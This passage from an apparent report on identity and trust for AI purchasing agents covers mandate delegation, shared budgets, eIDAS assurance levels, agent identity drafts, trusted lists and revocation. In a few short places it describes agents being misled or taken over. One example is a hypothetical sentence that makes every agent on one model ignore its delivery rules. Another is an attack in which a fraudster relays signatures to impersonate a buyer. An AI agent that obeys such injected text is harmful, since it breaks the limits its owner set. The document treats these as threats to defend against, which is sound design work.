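GLEIF uses the term "policy engine" for the program that performs the run-time check. In its planned pilot for supplier payments, the agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, confirms the delivery and prepares a payment. The policy engine then checks the mandate, sanctions lists, approved vendors and limits before any money moves. GLEIF considers five possible operators for the engine: the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialised start-up, or the buyer itself. A bank fits the existing liability rules but may be slow to build one. A large company can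 run its own engine and keep its data private, but most small firms can't.

The bank would check the bearings order too late, because it doesn't see the transaction until the manufacturer pays, thirty days after the supplier ships the goods. The check has to happen when the agent places the order, so the manufacturer or a service that works for it has to do it.

Speed is a lesser problem. GLEIF estimates that verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier has up-to-date copies of the keys and withdrawal records. If it has to fetch them first, the check takes several seconds. That delay is fine for a bearings dealer but too long for an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments a day.

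### When an agent delegates to another agent

The purchasing agent may start other agents to help it and give them part of its authority. Each delegation may narrow the scope, amount and duration of that authority or leave them unchanged, but may not expand them.

Suppose a mandate consists of a set of permitted purchases S, a maximum amount A and a period T. When a parent agent p gives a mandate to a child agent c, all three conditions must hold:

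- S(c) ⊆ S(p): the child may buy only things that the parent may buy
- A(c) ≤ A(p): the child's limit is no higher than the parent's
- T(c) ⊆ T(p): the child's period lies within the parent's

The manufacturer might let the purchasing agent buy bearings and lubricants for up to €10,000 in December. The agent could then let a helper buy bearings for up to €6,000 between 7 and 18 December. If the helper's mandate ran into January or included power tools, the supplier should reject it, even if every signature on it was valid. The supplier can check a chain of any length by comparing each mandate with the one before it, if the helper presents them all.

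The rule also limits the damage from a misled agent. An attacker who takes control of the helper can order bearings for twelve days at most but can't spend the lubricants budget or extend the helper's mandate.

None of the technical forms fully enforces the rule yet. OAuth token exchange can record a chain of actors, but the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main contents. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the login server has to narrow the authority when it issues each token. GLEIF wants the mandate to include explicit limits on further delegation. It hasn't decided whether an agent should be able to pass on its mandate or whether a human should issue one to each agent separately. Its pilot for supplier payments excludes chains of agents. Requiring a human to approve each helper agent would be safer but would remove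 much of the benefit of letting agents divide up work.

### Two valid mandates and one budget

Even perfect enforcement of the narrowing rule would not keep the agents within their budget. Suppose the €10,000 is the manufacturer's total budget for December. The purchasing agent starts two helpers, one for bearings and one for lubricants. Either might need more than half the budget, so the agent gives each a mandate for up to €6,000. Both mandates follow the rule because each is below €10,000, but together they allow the helpers to spend €12,000.

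The first helper orders bearings for €5,500 from the German supplier. The second orders lubricants for €5,800 from a dealer in Austria. Both sellers check everything they can:

| Check | Bearings, €5,500 | Lubricants, €5,800 |
|---|---|---|
| All signatures in the chain are valid | Yes | Yes |
| The mandate covers the goods and the date | Yes | Yes |
| The order is within the helper's €6,000 | Yes | Yes |
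| The helper's limit is within the parent's €10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer has not withdrawn the mandate | Yes | Yes |
| Both orders together are within €10,000 | Seller can't tell | Seller can't tell |

Together the helpers have spent €11,300, which is €1,300 too much. Neither helper exceeded its mandate, and neither seller overlooked anything.

Checking signatures can't reveal the overspending because each check uses only one document, its signature and the public key. The result is the same whatever else the manufacturer has bought, and the overspending shows only when the two orders are considered together. A stronger key or a more careful identity check on the CFO wouldn't help.

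Showing both mandates to both sellers would not help either, because limits that add up to €12,000 are harmless if each helper spends €4,000. The sellers would have to know about each other's orders, and the manufacturer may not want its suppliers to know what it buys elsewhere.

A single mandate can cause the same problem. The bearings helper could place a €4,000 order in Germany and another in Italy. Each order is below the €6,000 limit, but together they exceed it. A mandate should therefore state whether its limit applies to each order or to all orders combined. A supplier can check a per-order limit alone, but to check a combined limit it needs to know how much the agent has already spent.

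The simplest remedy is to divide the budget so that the limits add up to no more than the total, for example €6,000 for bearings and €4,000 for lubricants. The helpers then don't need to share records, but one may run out of money while the other has some left over. The purchasing agent also has to add the limits correctly, and each helper still has to track its own orders.

The other remedy is a central ledger that the manufacturer or its policy engine keeps. Before placing an order, a helper sends the ledger a request to reserve the amount. The ledger adds this to what the helpers have already spent or reserved, and approves the request only if the total stays within €10,000. After the bearings order, €4,500 is left, so the ledger rejects the €5,800 request for lubricants. If someone cancels an order, the ledger releases the money.

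The ledger has to check the balance and record the reservation in one uninterruptible step. Otherwise, both helpers could read the €10,000 balance before either had reserved anything, and both would get approval. This is more likely with software agents than with human buyers, because agents can send their requests within the same fraction of a second.

To make the ledger useful to outsiders, the manufacturer can have it sign each approval, including the supplier's name, the amount and a single-use number. The German supplier would then ask for the agent's mandate, the signed approval for this order and proof of the company's identity. It wouldn't need to see the budget or any other purchase. The approval also gives the supplier evidence if the manufacturer's ledger has miscounted.

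But the ledger must be available whenever an agent tries to buy something. A manufacturer that can't accept interruptions could combine the two remedies by giving each helper a small fixed allowance to use when the ledger is offline and requiring a reservation for everything else. If it set aside €500 of the €10,000 for each helper in advance, the helpers could keep buying during an outage and still stay within the total.

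## Mapping assurance levels between schemes

The German supplier now has ways to check an order from the Portuguese manufacturer's agent. The next order may come from a Polish firm whose agent has a credential from a different issuer, which uses different checks. The supplier can't study every issuer's procedures, so it needs a common scale on which someone else has already rated them. EU governments have built such a scale for national eIDs.

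### How a national eID gets its level

Suppose Portugal wants other countries to accept a new identity app. Under the European Union's regulation, the state can issue the app itself, commission it, or recognise one that a private company issues independently. People must be able to use it for at least one Portuguese public service. Portugal decides which assurance level to claim, and other governments then examine the claim in a peer review. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1568* (2025) governs the review, and the whole process works like this:

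1. At least six months before formally notifying the app, Portugal sends a description to the Commission and the other member states. The main document is a mapping, which compares the app with each requirement in the Annex on assurance levels.
2. Portugal presents the app to the Cooperation Group, in which the member states work together on digital identity.
3. Any member state can send reviewers. They normally form three working groups: one for enrolment, one for the credential and the login, and one for the organisations behind them. They read the documents, ask questions and may hold technical seminars.
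4. The review takes up to three months, or five if all the countries involved agree. The reviewers write a report, and Portugal can comment on it.
5. The Cooperation Group publishes an opinion on whether and how the app meets the requirements for the claimed level.
6. Portugal notifies the app to the Commission, which adds it to the official list within a month. Public bodies elsewhere then have up to 12 months to start accepting it.

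Even if Portugal notifies the app as early as it can, acceptance may not become compulsory until 19 months after the first description.

Portugal can withhold documents from the reviewers for reasons such as national security or trade secrets, and the final report then lists the missing items but not the reasons. A critical opinion wouldn't necessarily keep the app off the list, because notification doesn't require a favourable one. The pressure on Portugal probably comes from every other government being able to read the opinion. Portugal must report any later change to the app that could affect its security, and any member state can ask for a review of the changed parts.

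### The at-or-above rule

Once the app is on the list, Article 6 determines who has to accept it. With the levels again numbered 1 to 3, a public body must accept a foreign credential if:

credential's level ≥ level the service requires ≥ 2

| Foreign credential | Service requires low | Service requires substantial | Service requires high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Substantial | No duty | Must accept | No duty |
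| High | No duty | Must accept | Must accept |

A service that requires only level low doesn't have to accept any foreign credential, even one at level high, though it may do so voluntarily.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a draft from the eIDAS negotiations, would have made public bodies accept any listed credential at level substantial, even for services that required level high at home. They could have insisted on high only for categories of service that the Commission had approved. Under the final rule, a public body never has to accept a foreign credential below the level it has set for the service. This limit makes a legal duty to accept foreign credentials much easier for governments to agree to, and it would do the same for a duty to accept agents' credentials.

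### Certification and the separate route for wallets

Since the 2024 amendment, certification has replaced part of the peer review. Accredited assessment bodies must certify that a national scheme meets the cybersecurity requirements, including those for its assurance level. Other governments no longer review the certified parts but can ask for more information about them. A certificate lasts up to five years, with a vulnerability assessment every two years. The assessment body must cancel it if the country does not fix a known vulnerability within three months.

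Assessment bodies give the scheme regular specialist checks, whereas a peer review usually happens only once unless the scheme changes. But member states designate these bodies themselves. The Austrian government could previously raise questions about the Portuguese app directly, and now has to rely more on an assessor that Portugal may have designated.

Assessment bodies certify each wallet and the eID scheme behind it, and the Commission publishes a list of certified wallets. Where no European certification scheme covers a requirement, each country writes its own scheme and sends the draft to the Cooperation Group, which may comment. Other governments can therefore influence the rules for certifying a wallet, but they don't peer review the wallet itself.

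Wallets also need no mapping, because they must all meet assurance level high. A public body that requires electronic identification must accept every wallet, whatever level its service needs. This is the simplest arrangement for a relying party, but it depends on excluding every credential below level high.

### Where mapping loses information

Before eIDAS, an EU-funded pilot project called STORK connected national eIDs using four levels. The international standard ISO/IEC 29115 also has four. In the preamble to the 2014 regulation, the legislators named levels 2, 3 and 4 of both scales as models for the three eIDAS levels, which gives this rough correspondence:

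| STORK | ISO/IEC 29115 | eIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (low) | None |
| 2 | 2 (medium) | Low |
| 3 | 3 (high) | Substantial |
| 4 | 4 (very high) | High |

A credential at level 1 of the ISO standard has no equivalent in eIDAS. The level names can also mislead, because "high" in the ISO standard corresponds to "substantial" in eIDAS.

Levels that correspond can still rest on different checks. The Council of the European Union's 2013 draft equated level "high" with STORK level 4 and required the applicant to have appeared in person, at enrolment or earlier. The EU now lets people with a "substantial" credential complete the remaining checks for a wallet remotely. A relying party that still equates "high" with STORK level 4 might wrongly assume that somebody has met the holder.

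A cautious mapping also has to round down. If a national credential meets every requirement for "substantial" and all but one for "high", it is mapped as "substantial", and relying parties abroad can't see how close it came to "high". Mapping twice can lose more. Universities use the REFEDS Assurance Framework, which is maintained by the Research and Education Federations group. *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (Van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's "high" level of identity checking as broadly comparable to levels 2 to 3 on the American identity scale. If someone converts an American level 3 credential to REFEDS "high" and then back, a cautious reader has to assume level 2, even though the credential itself hasn't changed.

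### National eIDs in research

REFEDS limits this loss by letting a university state separately how it checked a researcher's identity, whether it ever reassigns an old identifier to someone else, and how current the researcher's affiliation information is. The university can also use one of two ready-made bundles, Cappuccino and Espresso.

However, few universities send any of this. Many of their systems don't store the necessary information, and universities seldom rely on other institutions' identities, so they see little need to send it. A research service therefore can't tell a researcher whose identity was checked well from one whose identity wasn't checked. Van Dijk and colleagues write that this in effect reduces the identity to "junk", even though universities have usually checked their researchers properly.

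Their assessment, for a research login community called AARC, asked whether national eIDs could fill the gap. They concluded that the eIDs' identity checks are strong but that the eIDs are not a solution on their own, for several reasons:

- An eID doesn't include the holder's affiliation. In high-energy physics, access usually depends on a person's institution, and their identity as a citizen doesn't matter. In genomics, both matter, and access usually also depends on membership of a project that has signed agreements with the data providers.
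- Coverage is uneven. Use of national eIDs ranged from over 90% in the Netherlands to about 22% in Germany. In summer 2025, Ireland, Iceland and Hungary had no connections to the eIDAS network at all.
- The network can check an identity only when the user logs in. A service can't check it again during a long computation, so it can't withdraw access if the user's attributes change in the meantime.
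- Many research projects include people from outside the EU.

Van Dijk and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the wallet, which then focused mainly on government uses. They suggested that the state confirm a person's identity and the university add their affiliation.

The Portuguese manufacturer is in a similar position. Its eID can reach level high and still lack the agent's mandate, which the supplier needs most after the firm's name. The limit on repeated checks would also be a problem for an agent that works through the night after one login in the morning.

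### What the proposed agent levels grade

No law sets assurance levels for AI agents, but several individuals have proposed some in Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed the four drafts below, and each expires after six months unless its author updates it.

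*AgentID* (Uzua, 2026), a draft unrelated to AgentDID, grades how carefully a registry has checked the agent's owner. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) grades what the agent's key is anchored to, such as a physical security chip. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) combines the issuer's standing and checks of the software in one scale. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) calculates a score mostly from how the agent operates.

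| Draft | Lowest level | Highest level | What the German supplier still wouldn't know at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzua | Owner has confirmed an email address | Registry has verified the company's registration and legal entity | Whether the key is in secure hardware; how the software performs |
| Drake | Software only | Physical chip that its manufacturer vouches for and that backs only one identity | Which firm to invoice; how the software performs |
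| Sharif | No cryptographic identity | Manual security audit and compulsory revocation checks, plus everything required at lower levels | How carefully anyone checked the firm |
| Fane | "Blocked", for compromised or malicious agents | "Elevated", for sensitive tasks such as payments | How carefully anyone checked the firm |

Only Uzua's levels help with the supplier's first question, which firm is behind the agent. An agent could reach the top of the other three scales without a thorough check of its principal. In Drake's system it doesn't even need a human operator. This leaves the supplier without anyone to bill, though it suits Drake's purpose, which is partly to stop people from cheaply creating thousands of fake agents.

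The numbers can't be compared across drafts either. Level 3 means a verified company in Uzua's draft and scanned software in Sharif's, so a supplier that asked for "level 3" without naming the draft could get either one.

The levels on Sharif's ladder are also hard to transfer between organisations. An agent moves from L1 to L2 if the relying party already trusts its issuer, so the same credential can be L1 for one supplier and L2 for another. Yet the draft's sample credential lists a fixed level, "L2". Because each level includes the requirements of those below it, an agent with thoroughly audited code stays at L1 for any supplier that doesn't already trust its issuer. Sharif acknowledges that levels can be used across organisations only if they agree on what each one means. In the EU, the Annex and the peer reviews establish that shared meaning.

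Fane's score has the opposite weakness to the eIDAS minimum rule, because good results can compensate for bad ones. The July version of the draft uses nine factors. The success rate of signature checks counts for 25%, while uptime, completed actions and security alerts count for 15% each. Suppose an agent has complete data, the worst possible result for security alerts and perfect results for everything else:

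score = 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

A score of 0.8 or higher counts as "Elevated", so on the formula alone this agent would qualify for payments despite serious security alerts. The draft's own example contradicts this threshold by pairing a score of 0.82 with the lower level "standard".

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Past behaviour can still be useful to a relying party, but it doesn't have to be part of an identity level. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a September working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, keeps the two apart. In its design, an identity credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, and a separate profile contains the evidence that the agent stays within its limits.

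A profile covers one deployed system, including its model, tools, settings and accountable owner. It makes a limited claim that somebody can test: the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Three levels show where the evidence comes from:

- Level 1: the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests.
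- Level 2: the institution tests the agent in its own environment.
- Level 3: a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

These levels grade the evidence and not the agent's powers. An agent that only reads files and one that moves money could both have a level 3 profile. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline:

headline level = min(autonomy, setting, actions, controls)

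The four levels stay separate, so a relying party can see which part is weak. This avoids the main disadvantage of the eIDAS minimum.

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank's agent that handles problem payments. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, with a person approving every important action. It may not move money or contact customers. The agent's credential refers to this profile, so a payments platform can see which system is calling and what the bank has cleared it to do. When the software supplier releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. The bank's own identity credential could stay valid throughout, because the bank hasn't changed.

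If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than the institution's policy describes. This standard is stricter than checking whether an approval button exists.

Nobody has yet shown that the profiles predict how agents behave. Hsu and colleagues want institutions to start by compiling profiles for real agents, and to check whether different reviewers classify the same agent the same way. They also warn that a profile describes an agent at one moment, while agents keep changing. In both of their worked examples, the claim expires after a month, or earlier if something important changes.

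### Two credentials at level low

Suppose a future scheme grades agents' credentials on four points, using the eIDAS names low, substantial and high. For software evidence, these grades could mean the three levels of a reliability profile. The German supplier then receives two orders for bearings, each for €12,000 on thirty days' credit, one from the Portuguese manufacturer's agent and the other from an online trader's agent.

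| | Manufacturer's agent | Trader's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's identity | High: an official register confirms the firm | Low: the issuer saw a company document that looked valid |
| Key protection | Substantial: resists moderately capable attackers | High: a security chip prevents copying |
| Mandate | Substantial: signed limits on goods, amount and payment terms | Substantial: signed limits of the same kind |
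| Software evidence | Low: the firm's own description | High: tests by an independent laboratory |
| Minimum | Low | Low |

When each credential is reduced to a single assurance level, the two look identical. If the supplier requires the level "substantial", it rejects both and loses a good customer. If it accepts "low", it also ships €12,000 of bearings to a trader that may have copied its company document from a real firm.

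With separate grades, the supplier can require a grade of substantial for the first three points and accept any grade for the software. The manufacturer's agent then qualifies, but the trader's doesn't. If the manufacturer's agent misreads the stock figures and orders bearings the firm doesn't need, the supplier still knows which firm placed the order and that it was within the mandate. If the trader doesn't exist, the quality of its agent's software won't help the supplier get paid.

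Another relying party might prefer the trader's credential. The operator of a free public database wants to keep out badly behaved agents but doesn't charge its users, so it may not care who owns an agent as long as somebody has tested it.

### One level or separate grades

A single level makes a legal duty simple. Separate grades can carry a duty too, if relying parties have to accept any credential that meets their minimum on every point:

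gᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every point i

Here g is the credential's grade on a point and r is the required grade. The difficulty is the number of combinations. With three grades on each of four points, relying parties could choose among 3⁴ = 81 sets of requirements, compared with three on a single scale. An issuer wouldn't know which set to aim for, and a small parts dealer would struggle to choose one. Experience with REFEDS also suggests many issuers wouldn't fill in all the grades.

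A better solution may be to combine only the grades that depend on each other. The trader's mandate shows why. Its limits are precise and its signature is valid, but the supplier doesn't really know who signed it, so the mandate is worth no more than the identity check. A stolen key would undermine the mandate in the same way. Identity, key and mandate form a chain, and a fraudster will attack the weakest part. The minimum rule suits these three:

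authority level = min(principal's identity, key protection, mandate)

The manufacturer's agent would have a substantial authority level, and the trader's agent would have a low one. Software evidence would remain a separate grade that relying parties could ask for. A duty to accept could then depend on the authority level alone, under the same rule as in Article 6, that the level must be at or above the one required.

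The separation isn't perfect, because the quality of the software can matter to the supplier too, as it did when a thief's email misled the agent. A delivery rule in the mandate would stop that fraud, but for an agent with broader powers, the supplier might reasonably ask for evidence about its software as well.

### Who would review the schemes

Peer review suits governments because they have to accept each other's credentials, so they have a reason to examine them closely. Private issuers of agent credentials would be reviewing their competitors. They could delay a rival's scheme, or review each other leniently to avoid trouble.

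The wallet route, in which accredited assessors certify schemes and governments comment on the certification rules, looks like a better template. The assessors should examine an issuer's procedures instead of each agent, since an agent's model may change several times during one review. Firms could prove their identity with an eID or wallet that has already been through the EU process, so the new work would be assessing how issuers handle agents' keys and mandates.

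Software evidence would need different assessors and much more frequent checks. An EU certificate can last five years, while the claims in Hsu and colleagues' examples last one month. Hsu and colleagues leave open who would qualify as an independent assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, and whether a registry should check samples of the profiles. They plan to settle these questions only in the fourth of five phases, after institutions have tested their own agents.

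The German supplier would not have to accept a scheme's credentials, even if the scheme were well reviewed. Neither Article 6 nor the duty to accept wallets applies to a typical parts supplier, and neither covers agents' credentials. The European Union's regulation also lets a country set terms for private firms that want to use its eID login, while public bodies in other countries can use it free of charge.

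Contracts are likely to come before legislation. An online trading portal could make its sellers accept agents with a certain authority level, much as a card network can set conditions for shops. Regulators could also require certain evidence in their own sectors. US banking regulators have so far done the opposite, as Hsu and colleagues point out. In April 2026 the regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management.

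A legal duty would also have a limited effect. When an Austrian public body accepts a Portuguese eID, it accepts the proof of who is logging in, but the person still has to qualify for the service. Similarly, the law could require a supplier to accept that an agent acts for the manufacturer within a valid mandate, but the supplier could still refuse thirty days' credit if the manufacturer had a history of unpaid bills.

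## Finding trusted issuers and withdrawing trust

A valid signature on a credential proves little if the German supplier has never heard of the issuer, because a fraudster can generate a key, pose as an issuer and sign a credential in the Portuguese manufacturer's name.

Someone the supplier already trusts has to vouch for the issuer. In the EU, governments do this by publishing signed lists of issuers. Under OpenID Federation, a technical standard, organisations vouch for each other in a chain.

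### The EU's signed lists

Article 22 of the European Union's regulation requires each member state to publish a trusted list, a signed file that software can read. The list names the country's qualified trust service providers and the qualified services each one offers, such as issuing certificates for electronic seals or issuing attestations of attributes. Accredited bodies audit these providers at least every two years. A provider may start a qualified service only after the list shows its qualified status. The Commission publishes another signed file, the list of trusted lists, which records where to find each national list and which certificates belong to its publisher.

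Suppose a Portuguese provider has signed the attestation that the manufacturer operates an agent with a certain public key. The supplier's software would check the provider like this:

1. It starts with certificates that the Commission has printed in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The supplier or its software company installed them beforehand.
2. It downloads the list of trusted lists and checks the signature with those certificates.
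3. It looks up Portugal and finds the address of the Portuguese list and the certificates for checking it.
4. It downloads the Portuguese list and checks that signature too.
5. It looks for the provider and checks that it has qualified status for issuing attestations. Qualified status for time stamps alone would not be enough.
6. It checks the signature on the attestation with the key in the provider's entry, and then checks whether the provider has revoked the attestation.

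The supplier's trust anchor here is the Commission, so the supplier doesn't have to know anything about Portuguese providers. A qualified attestation from one member state counts as qualified in all the others.

Even the certificates in step 1 change from time to time. The European Commission's *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation* describes how software can keep up. When the Commission replaces its certificates, it archives a signed version of the list that announces the new ones, and software can follow these versions from the certificates in the Official Journal to the current set. Relying parties have 15 days to adjust. Occasionally the Commission publishes a new notice and restarts the sequence, and it scheduled one for 14 April 2026. SiVa's *LOTL update April 2026* (2026) warned users of this signature-checking program that they would be unable to load the list of trusted lists or any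 national list unless they updated their settings before 29 April. A supplier that missed the change might have had to reject genuine credentials from every country, though it wouldn't have accepted forged ones.

The lists also have gaps. Article 22 only requires them to cover qualified providers, although other private bodies may issue attestations. A provider outside the EU can have equivalent status only if the EU has recognised its country's services in an agreement or a legal act. Public bodies that issue attestations from their own registers are listed separately, as are peer-reviewed national eID schemes. None of these lists has a category for issuers of AI agents' credentials, so the supplier can only find issuers that vouch for the company behind the agent.

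### A chain from the issuer to the anchor

*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines a method for establishing trust that any group of organisations can use without government involvement. Universities and research institutes have used similar trust mechanisms for more than a decade. Each member publishes a signed statement about itself, usually at a fixed address on its website, that lists its public keys and the organisations directly above it. Each of those organisations also signs a statement about the member that includes the member's keys.

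Suppose the agent's credential comes from a small issuer in Lisbon. The issuer belongs to a Portuguese industry association, which belongs to a European trade federation. The German supplier already has the federation's public key, perhaps because its own association is a member too.

1. The supplier's software downloads the issuer's statement about itself, which names the industry association.
2. It downloads the association's statement about itself, which names the trade federation.
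3. It asks the association for its statement about the issuer.
4. It asks the trade federation for its statement about the association.
5. It checks every signature and expiry date and applies any rules that the statements contain.

| Statement | Where the key for checking it comes from | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer about itself | Association's statement about the issuer | 14 December |
| Association about the issuer | Trade federation's statement about the association | 9 December |
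| Trade federation about the association | Trade federation's statement about itself | 12 December |
| Trade federation about itself | Copy that the supplier already has | 31 December |

A fraudster can write a statement about itself but can't forge the association's signature on the next statement. The chain expires as soon as any statement in it does, here on 9 December, and the supplier then has to collect a new chain.

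Organisations higher in the chain can also set policy for those below. If the trade federation allows its issuers two signature methods, the association can narrow this to one but can't add a third. If the association's rules contradict the federation's, the whole chain is invalid. This is similar to the narrowing rule for mandates, except that the standard makes enforcing this one part of checking the chain. The trade federation can also limit the number of organisations between itself and an issuer. With a limit of one, the association can admit issuers, but not another association that admits issuers of its own.

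A member can also carry trust marks, which are signed statements that it meets certain requirements. The trade federation could create one for issuers whose handling of agents' mandates has passed an audit. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where a government sets the rules and private garages inspect the vehicles. The supplier has to check who issued the mark, because a federation can allow members to sign their own.

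A valid chain shows only that the issuer belongs to the federation. The standard largely doesn't address whether members are reliable or honest. EU law sets the conditions for a place on a trusted list, but a federation's operator sets its own, so a careless operator could admit a fraudster. *Automated Trust* (Radosz, 2025), a blog post for the identity company SecureAuth, suggests combining the standard with official accreditation modelled on Australia's Consumer Data Right, under which a regulator approves companies before they can receive consumers' data.

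If the issuer's chain leads only to anchors the supplier doesn't know, the supplier can't use the standard to establish trust. For a supplier with customers across Europe, the EU lists are therefore the better starting point, at least for company identities. A federation suits a single industry whose members want rules for agents before the law provides any.

### What a decentralised identifier leaves open

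In AgentDID and the Berlin prototype, software looks up a decentralised identifier on a shared ledger to get the holder's current public key. The holder can replace a lost or stolen key and keep the same identifier, so business partners don't have to update their records.

The lookup shows which key belongs to the identifier, but not who created the identifier or what that party is entitled to certify. A fraudster could create an identifier, claim to be the Portuguese commercial register and issue a credential to an invented firm. The lookup would return the correct key for that identifier, and every signature would be valid. The supplier would still need to find the identifier on a trusted list or in a chain that leads to the supplier's trust anchor.

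Who may issue a credential also depends on what the credential states. The manufacturer is the primary source for its own agent's spending limit, so it can sign a mandate stating that limit itself. Once the supplier has the manufacturer's key from a trusted issuer, it can check the mandate without looking for another issuer. The supplier would have less reason to believe a qualified provider that stated the limit without asking the manufacturer.

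### Checks in both directions

The manufacturer's agent also has to check the supplier. A fraudster could copy the supplier's website, advertise cheap bearings and ask the agent for its mandate, which would reveal the highest price the agent may pay. The fraudster could also contact the real supplier at the same time, pass the supplier's random number to the agent and send back the agent's signature, so that the supplier would mistake the fraudster for the manufacturer. To prevent both attacks, the agent has to establish who is asking and include the recipient's identity in what it signs.

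Article 5b of the European Union's regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring businesses that rely on EU wallets to register. A business declares what data it will request and why, and gives its name, contact details and any registration number. Its home country publishes these details in a signed, machine-readable form, and a supervisory body can suspend or cancel the registration if the business uses wallets fraudulently. An intermediary, such as a trading portal that requests data for its sellers, counts as a relying party itself and may not store the content of the transaction.

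If the German supplier wanted data from the manufacturer's wallet, it would register in Germany. The manufacturer's software could then verify that the request came from the supplier and covered only the data the supplier had declared. Software can compare a registration number more reliably than a person who glances at a name on a phone, but it needs the right number. If the agent took the number from the fraudster's website, the fraudster would pass the check, so the number should come from a company register or an earlier invoice.

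Registration doesn't show that the supplier has any bearings to sell or owns the bank account on its invoice. Article 5b also applies only to EU wallets, so a supplier that accepts an agent's own credential doesn't have to register. In that case, the supplier's system would also present a credential, and the purchasing agent would check that credential's issuer in the same way. In OpenID Federation, a signed message can carry both parties' trust chains, preferably ending at the same trust anchor. EU wallets can also authenticate each other, which could help when both companies have one.

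### Gateways between two organisations

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires checks in both directions. It is an Internet-Draft from March 2026 that was due to expire on 16 September, and the IETF has not endorsed it. In one of its examples, which resembles the bearings order, a company's agent contacts a supplier's agent run by a different provider.

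The draft divides the world into trust domains, each with its own rules. Every domain must name its trust anchors and decide which credentials and assurance levels it accepts. A gateway controls what crosses the boundary:

1. The purchasing agent sends the gateway its token and a description of the task.
2. The gateway checks the request against its policy and asks a login server for a token that the supplier's domain will accept.
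3. The server issues one with only the rights needed for the task.
4. The supplier's agent receives the request with the new token and a record of the principal and any agents in between.
5. The gateway and the supplier check whether anyone has revoked the credentials.
6. The systems involved record what they did, for later audits.

The draft by King and colleagues covers more of the transaction than trusted lists or OpenID Federation do, because it includes delegation and record-keeping. It requires the domains to establish trust with each other, for example by configuring anchors in advance, but doesn't explain how to assess a stranger's issuer, which is what the German supplier needs most. The EU lists or a federation could fill that gap. The draft also leaves many details of its tokens and delegation records to a later version.

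### Stopping an agent, a mandate, an issuer or a scheme

Trust can end for reasons of very different scope, and a stop should affect no more than necessary.

| What has to stop | Typical reason | Who acts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mandate | The firm ends the agent's authority to buy | Manufacturer | The agent's other tasks, such as asking for quotes |
| One agent | Someone has stolen its key or misled it | Manufacturer, through the issuer | The firm's other agents |
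| One issuer | It fails to fix poor identity checks | Supervisory body, or the organisation above it in a federation | Credentials from other issuers |
| A whole scheme | A security breach makes its credentials unreliable | The country responsible | Other countries' schemes |

The European Union's regulation requires a qualified issuer to publish the revocation of a single credential within 24 hours of receiving a request, and the revocation takes effect on publication. Relying parties must be able to check the credential's status automatically and free of charge, even after it would have expired. These rules cover qualified certificates and qualified attestations of attributes. Issuers without qualified status have no such deadline.

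Revocation is permanent. Countries may allow seal certificates to be suspended temporarily, but the article on qualified attestations has no equivalent provision. This is inconvenient because a manufacturer may want to pause an agent for an hour while someone investigates an unusual order. King and colleagues recommend reversible suspension, after which the credential keeps its original expiry date.

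If an issuer breaks the rules, the supervisory body normally gives it time to fix the problem. If the issuer doesn't fix it, the body can withdraw its qualified status, depending in particular on how serious the failure is and how long it has lasted. The body must then have the trusted list updated. OpenID Federation has no revocation procedure of its own, although a federation can add one. Instead, the organisation above an issuer stops signing statements about it. If those statements last seven days, as the samples in the standard do, a supplier that keeps using a stored chain could continue to accept a rejected issuer for up to a week.

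Article 10 covers withdrawing trust from a whole national eID scheme. If a breach makes cross-border logins unreliable, the country must suspend or revoke those logins, or the affected parts, without delay and inform the other member states and the Commission. If it hasn't fixed the problem within three months, it must withdraw the scheme. Article 10 doesn't apply to wallets, but Article 5e has similar rules for them. The country must suspend the wallets without undue delay and, if the breach is severe enough, withdraw them straight away. If it can't fix the problem within three months of the suspension, it must withdraw the wallets and revoke their validity. It must also inform relying parties, which Article 10 doesn't mention.

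The wallets stay suspended during the three months allowed for repairs. A suspension would also affect every honest firm with a wallet from that country, so those firms' agents could suddenly lose access to new suppliers.

Neither article covers a flaw in the agents themselves. Suppose an attacker finds a sentence that makes every agent built on a certain model ignore its delivery rules. The wallets and issuers still work properly, so no country has to suspend anything, even though thousands of agents with valid credentials are unsafe. A scheme for AI agents would need a way to stop all agents that run a particular model or software version. That requires a record of what each agent runs, which a credential for the owner alone doesn't provide.

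### Status checks and short-lived credentials

A revocation protects the supplier only once the supplier knows about it. The supplier can ask the issuer about the credential at every order, or it can download a status list, a signed file in which the issuer records the status of each of its credentials. Alternatively, the issuer can issue credentials that last only minutes. The agent then has to request new ones regularly, and the issuer can stop the agent by refusing a request.

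| Method | When the supplier stops accepting the agent | What the issuer learns | If the issuer's server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at each order | At the next order | Which supplier is checking which agent, and when | Supplier must reject the order or accept it unchecked |
| Downloaded status list | After the next download | That the supplier downloaded the list | Supplier can use its old copy for a while |
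| Short-lived credential | When the current credential expires | That the agent is active | Agent stops when its credential expires |

Individual queries give the fastest result but the least privacy, because an issuer could work out who supplies the manufacturer and how often the manufacturer orders. Under the European Union's regulation, the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking transactions, unless the user explicitly allows it. With a status list, the supplier downloads thousands of entries at once, and the issuer can't see which entry it needed.

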